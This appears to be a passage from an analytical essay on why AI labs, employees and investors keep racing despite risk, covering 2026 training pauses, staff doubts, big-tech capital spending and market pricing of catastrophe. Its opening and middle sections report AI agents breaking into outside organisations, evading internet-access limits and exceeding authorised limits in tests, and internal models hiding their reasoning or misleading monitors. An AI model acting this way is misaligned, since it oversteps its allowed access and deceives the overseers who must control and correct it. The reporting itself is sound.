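Companies have also given up time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting that run.

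On September 20, an agent in training got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would then pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

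Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses cost money. In Gan's model, a lab acting alone gains 2.75% from each month it saves. At that rate, a complete two-week stop would cost about 1.3% of a company's value, or roughly $11 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI stopped only part of its training in August, so it probably lost less.

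In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition has some logic, since a leader can reduce the danger more by slowing down than a follower can, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But WGCU describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck, so neither may ever have a lead it considers significant. An unconditional promise might also have given OpenAI the trust that the firms in *Racing to Ruin* lack, by persuading it that Anthropic was willing to stop.

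The table compares what each motive would lead people to do. Shared belief here means thinking that the danger is small or that nobody can avoid it by acting alone.

| Act | Vested interest | Shared belief | Legal or reputational pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning before shares vest | Stay until they vest | Stay, since leaving changes nothing | Leave only to avoid blame |
| Signing a letter on pacing | Sign if it is safe and would bind rivals too | Sign only if an industry-wide limit seems possible | Sign to be on record as having objected |
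| Pausing training | Pause if continuing would cost more | Pause only if new evidence changes minds | Pause soon after a public incident |
| Shelving a model | Shelve it if lawsuits or lost customers would cost more than it earns | Shelve it if tests show more danger than expected | Shelve it while investigators are watching |
| Delaying a listing | Wait for a better share price | List when the company needs money | Wait until the scandal has passed |
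| Withdrawing a pledge to pause | Withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive | Withdraw it when pausing alone seems useless | Keep it to avoid criticism, or drop it before anyone can sue over it |
| Continuing to race | Continue while the prize is worth it | Continue | Slow down where courts or regulators can punish |

The timing of the summer pauses suggests that they were a response to pressure. They followed break-ins at other organisations, and most lasted only weeks. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies, and Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A court might treat the leaders' own warnings as proof of what they knew, as plaintiffs hoped courts would treat the asbestos makers' letters. Lawyers therefore have reason to want fewer accidents and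 fewer frank statements. However, an accident also gives sincere people new evidence, so the pauses could reflect a change of mind.

OpenAI's decision to shelve its model is harder to attribute to public pressure, because the failures happened in internal tests. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and another break-in would have been very expensive, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. A company would reveal more about its motives by holding back a model that customers wanted and that had caused no trouble, while a rival released one just as capable.

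A late listing is the weakest of these signs. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, which once had the advantage over Anthropic, may now go public as soon as 2027, so its employees will have to wait longer to sell their shares on the stock market. But WGCU reports that the Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, and a fall like that would make any owner hesitate to go public.

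The withdrawn pledge fits both vested interest and the belief that it is useless for one company to stop alone. Anthropic dropped the pledge when competition was fierce, before it had sold shares to the public. Yet it paused some training in August, when nothing in its policy clearly required it to. It seems willing to make small sacrifices for safety but not to promise a large one in advance. thezvi reaches a similar view from the prospectus, in which he thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

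### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on November 24 that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear some unreleased models are too unsafe ever to release. She cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, adds that staff have begun to suspect their leaders are too focused on winning to care. Wright also reports that some researchers think people will always be able to outwit and control the models, while others want all new training to stop.

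Two dozen anonymous people can't represent companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, their accounts are evidence against a simple version of shared belief in which everyone inside these companies thinks the danger is under control. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, thinks the beliefs that matter are those of the people in charge. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he complains that chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest decide what to release.

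OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic is right that internal models can be unsafe, since the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. But that is a reason to be careful about training such models at all, not a reason to release them.

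#### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

A company can take risks that most of its employees would reject. Suppose releasing a model carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, while waiting carries a 6% chance of bankruptcy. Shareholders can't lose more than their whole investment, so a company that considered only their money would release the model. Almost any employee would rather risk her job than her life, so the company would release the model only if something kept its employees' preferences from affecting the decision.

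This could happen, for example, when a company can easily replace one engineer but not many at once. Suppose ten engineers must work on the release and all of them oppose it. If one refuses, the company replaces him within a week, so he loses $5 million in unvested shares and delays the release by only that week. If all ten refuse, the release stops for months. Each would refuse if he expected the others to, but none wants to do it alone. The five managers who take a gamble they would vote to ban are in much the same position.

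Hiring and secrecy can have similar effects. People who fear the technology most may not apply, and an interviewer looking for someone who "fits in" may reject those who do apply. A company can also share alarming results with only a small team, so everyone else keeps working in good faith. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies restrict information for ordinary commercial reasons, and most employees at any large company care more about their pay, colleagues and families than about where its products will lead in ten years.

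However, many employees may not oppose the risk. An engineer may accept a dangerous release because she shares her leaders' belief that the world is better off if their company leads the field. In that case the company isn't overriding her views, and protecting dissenters wouldn't change what the company does.

The theory that companies filter out concern is also easy to protect from contrary evidence. If researchers found no bias in hiring, a believer could say that the bias works through promotions, and if they found none there, that it works through office culture. It would be better to test specific claims, such as whether AI researchers who object to a release are more likely to leave than equally productive colleagues who don't.

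The company can't replace its most sought-after scientists within a week, as it could the ten engineers. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who challenge executives and influence policy. Any agreement the companies make with one another or with the government will have to satisfy these researchers too. If they privately think a model is too dangerous but keep working on it, they can't blame a lack of power as easily as a junior engineer can.

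## Investors in AI

AI developers also depend on investors, from the largest technology companies to people with pension savings. These investors can lose their money if AI earns too little to cover its cost. They can also help finance a catastrophe that would harm them along with everyone else. Selling in time would protect an investor from the financial loss but not from the catastrophe.

### What the largest companies are spending

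Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft are paying for much of the AI infrastructure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending (money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips) at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The nine-month figures in the table come from a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

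| Billions of dollars | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent by the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 176 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 106 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 497 |

(Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for the same nine months, probably because he includes some leased equipment.)

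Until recently the companies could pay for this easily. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested, but in the same months of 2026 the difference was $1.3 billion. They have begun to borrow heavily. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), these four and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. As debt grows, lenders will bear more of any loss, so shareholders will have less reason to be careful.

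### Why spending too little can seem worse

In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the usual defence of heavy investment in AI. He said on the company's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argued that Alphabet could use any excess equipment for its other services, but could lose its place among the leaders if it built too little.

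Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2025. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, quotes him as saying that wasting that much would be "very unfortunate", but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that a company might plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in five years and find that it was possible in three.

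Whether that is a good bet depends on numbers he didn't give. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence comes early, and building early wastes $200 billion if it comes late. Then the risk is justified only if missing it would cost Meta more than $800 billion.

The argument can also be right for each company and still lead them all to lose money. Suppose four companies can each spend 100 (in billions of dollars) on data centres. AI customers will pay 300 in total, after running costs, and the companies that build will share it equally. A company that stays out while others build loses 60 on its existing business. These are one company's results:

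| Rivals that build | It builds | It stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 |
| One | 50 | −60 |
| Two | 0 | −60 |
| Three | −25 | −60 |

Each company does better by building, whatever its rivals do. But if all four build, they lose a total of 100, when they would have lost nothing if none had built. No single company damages itself by choosing to build, just as Prince said that no bank could stop lending on its own.

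The result depends on how much a company loses by staying out. If it loses only 20, the fourth company should let the other three build. The result also depends on Pichai's point about reusing equipment. If each company could reuse spare capacity worth 30, all four could build and still make 5 each. But AI chips lose value quickly, and four companies with spare capacity at the same time would struggle to find other customers for it.

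Pichai's argument also sets no limit on spending. Alphabet's capital spending was $13 billion in the quarter he was discussing and averaged $44 billion a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. The possible waste has therefore more than tripled, yet the same argument would justify either amount. A company has to decide whether the next billion dollars will earn enough, and it can't tell that from the danger of investing nothing.

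### The case that revenue justifies the spending

Customers are already paying for a good deal of what these companies have built. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and software, took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Growth had been 82% in the previous quarter, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

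Google's cloud business is also profitable. Its quarterly operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, an increase of about $30 billion at an annual rate. That is 15% of the roughly $200 billion Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. If this year's spending produced a similar increase that lasted as long as the equipment, Alphabet would do well.

There are reasons to be less confident. Equipment reduces reported profit only once it is in use, so Alphabet's accounts don't yet show the full cost of what it has bought. Its cloud revenue includes sales of its AI chips, which customers may not buy every year. Some cloud customers are gambling on AI themselves, as Anthropic is with its long computing contracts. Railway revenue grew in the 1840s too, but came to less than half of what investors seemed to expect.

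The cloud figures did not reassure shareholders. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in that quarter, its second shortfall in a row, and its shares fell about 11% that evening. Alphabet had also lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies, so the spending wasn't the only bad news.

The evidence so far makes it hard to call the spending foolish. Demand is growing fast, but the companies are building for much more demand than they have seen.

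### Fund managers who fear a bubble and stay in

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month about their holdings and fears. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 34% named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy, up from 23% in October. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) explains that they were choosing the tail risk that worried them most, so they did not necessarily think AI shares were already in a bubble.

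According to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*, investors who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. More than half of all the investors surveyed expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

Yet most of these managers stayed in the market. A net 12% still held more technology shares than their benchmark, the index clients judge them against. This was down from 37% in October, the steepest monthly fall since 2006. About 3% expected a recession within a year. The managers kept 3.6% of their assets in cash, which the bank's analysts called "uber-low", according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

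These are totals, so the managers who fear a bubble may not be the ones with the extra technology shares. Still, a manager can have good personal reasons to hold shares she thinks are a poor investment. Suppose AI shares make up 30% of her index. She thinks they have a 60% chance of rising 30% this year and a 40% chance of falling 40%, for an average gain of 2%. Other shares will gain 5%.

| | AI shares rise | AI shares fall | Average |
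|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 12.5% | −8.5% | 4.1% |
| Fund without AI shares | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Suppose a fund manager's clients would earn more on average, at less risk, if she avoided AI shares, but she would then have a 60% chance of trailing the index by 7.5 percentage points. If clients leave any manager who trails by more than 5 points, she will probably lose them. Julian Robertson's fund lost clients this way before 2000. If the manager instead copies the index and AI shares crash, her clients lose money, but so do other managers' clients, and she keeps her job.

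This agency problem can arise even when managers judge the danger correctly, but it explains only part of their AI holdings. The manager in the example can cut AI shares from 30% of her fund to 10% without ever trailing by more than 5 points. She has no need to hold *more* of them than the index does, yet many managers did in October. Those managers may have expected prices to keep rising, perhaps hoping to sell before the others, like traders who ride a bubble. They may also have worried about rivals who held even more.

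Managers' sales in November fit both explanations, vested interest and shared belief. Semiconductor shares had fallen 27% since early October, which could have changed managers' minds about AI or convinced them it was time to sell. Other professionals remained optimistic. Goldman Sachs expected American shares to rise 17% over the next year, and Morgan Stanley called 2027 "the year to embrace risk". Both banks earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds, so they benefit from investors' confidence, although their analysts may well believe their forecasts.

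### Whether prices reflect the risk of catastrophe

Suppose an AI company would be worth 100 if it never had a serious accident. It has a 5% chance of causing one that destroys it and does 1,000 of damage to others. Its shares should be worth 95. The expected damage to others is 50, but because of limited liability this doesn't lower the share price.

If 400 of the damage would fall on other listed companies, their shares should be worth 20 less in total. Someone who owns a little of every company therefore has a financial reason to prevent the accident, but the AI company's own share price doesn't reflect that loss. These diversified investors also don't worry much about any one company going bankrupt, so they ask for little extra return to hold a dangerous one.

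Share prices can't reveal a fear of extinction, and neither can an employee's shareholding, because extinction would leave shares and bonds equally worthless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, suggest looking instead at real interest rates (rates after inflation). People save less if they expect to die soon or expect AI to make them rich. Borrowers must then offer savers more, so either belief should push real rates up.

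There is evidence that people plan this way. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

In the simplest version of the theory, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate. The earlier example of a 25% chance over ten years would add about 2.8 points. The ten-year real rate in the US was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Many other things affect interest rates, but investors as a group were evidently not acting as if such a danger was near. In an online essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

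#### What happens when a new model appears

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields (the interest that bonds pay at their current price) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had become more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of rapid growth.

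The fall came mostly around the 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predictions for the arrival of general AI. Share prices hardly reacted, even those of the chipmaker Nvidia. The bond result is fairly strong over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but over 30 days it could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of tests.

The releases may have made investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or limitless abundance. If only the second explanation were at work, their estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome would have fallen by about 0.1 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. A change in the chance of extinction would affect both equally and leave the ratio of their prices unchanged.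 The ratio moved for longer bonds, so something else affected prices. For example, AI may be shifting wealth to rich households that save more of it in safe bonds.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that bond yields fell after companies released models that they kept under their own control, but rose after releases that anyone could download. The average over all releases can therefore hide two opposite reactions. Together, these studies suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but not that they have priced in the risk of a catastrophe.

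#### Fear can raise the price of AI shares

Fear, as well as confidence, can raise share prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who worry that AI will take their jobs and buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares would do well in that case. In the model, a 1% chance per period of a sudden leap in AI makes the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares about twice that of other shares. A greater risk of extinction reduces this premium, because investors would not survive to benefit from the insurance. Chen had AI systems write nearly all of the paper and admits that it contains errors, so it is better as an illustration than as an estimate.

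Investors can respond to a disaster that many people would survive. Chow and colleagues cite two studies of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Finer (2021) found that shares fell further in American companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) concluded that markets priced in very little risk of nuclear weapons being used. Investors may have judged the risk correctly, or they may have seen no point in selling shares because they might not live to spend the money.

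For most people, buying AI shares isn't a self-damaging choice in this second sense. A saver who sells $10,000 of Alphabet shares only transfers them to someone else, and the danger stays the same. A large backer has more influence. Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could make further funding conditional on safety, so it can't as easily claim that its choice changes nothing.

### Founders whom shareholders cannot remove

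Unlike Prince, Zuckerberg has no reason to fear removal by shareholders, because his special shares give him a majority of Meta's votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of Alphabet's votes between them. Nobody has comparable control of Amazon or Microsoft.

Founder-controlled companies show little sign of holding back in the AI race, although we would expect them to if outside shareholders were forcing companies to compete. Between January and October, Alphabet and Meta, which their founders control, each raised the midpoint of their 2026 spending plans by 10–12%, and so did Amazon, which has no controlling founder. Alphabet plans to spend about 40% of its annualized revenue. Microsoft, which also has no controlling founder, spent 49% of its revenue in the third quarter. Four companies with different businesses can't settle the question, but shareholder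 pressure doesn't seem necessary for spending on this scale.

Some shareholders seem to want less spending on AI. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Microsoft continued its buybacks at a lower rate. Founders with voting control can more easily disappoint investors who want cash, but Amazon, which has no such founder, has not bought back shares since 2022.

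A founder's wealth is mostly in his own company, so heavy spending is some evidence that he believes in the investment. But Zuckerberg has said that an AI bubble is "quite possible" (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). He accepts that the money may be wasted and spends it anyway. A founder who owns a tenth of a company bears $20 billion of a $200 billion loss, which would hardly change his life if he is worth many times that.

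Zuckerberg may care more about what superintelligence will do and who builds it. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026) describes an August 2026 essay in which he argued that everyone should be able to direct superintelligence and defended the cost of building it. He may sincerely believe this would be good for the world, want power and a place in history, or both. Other Meta shareholders, many of whom are saving for retirement, may not care enough about either goal to risk $200 billion on it, but they can't outvote him and can only sell their shares.
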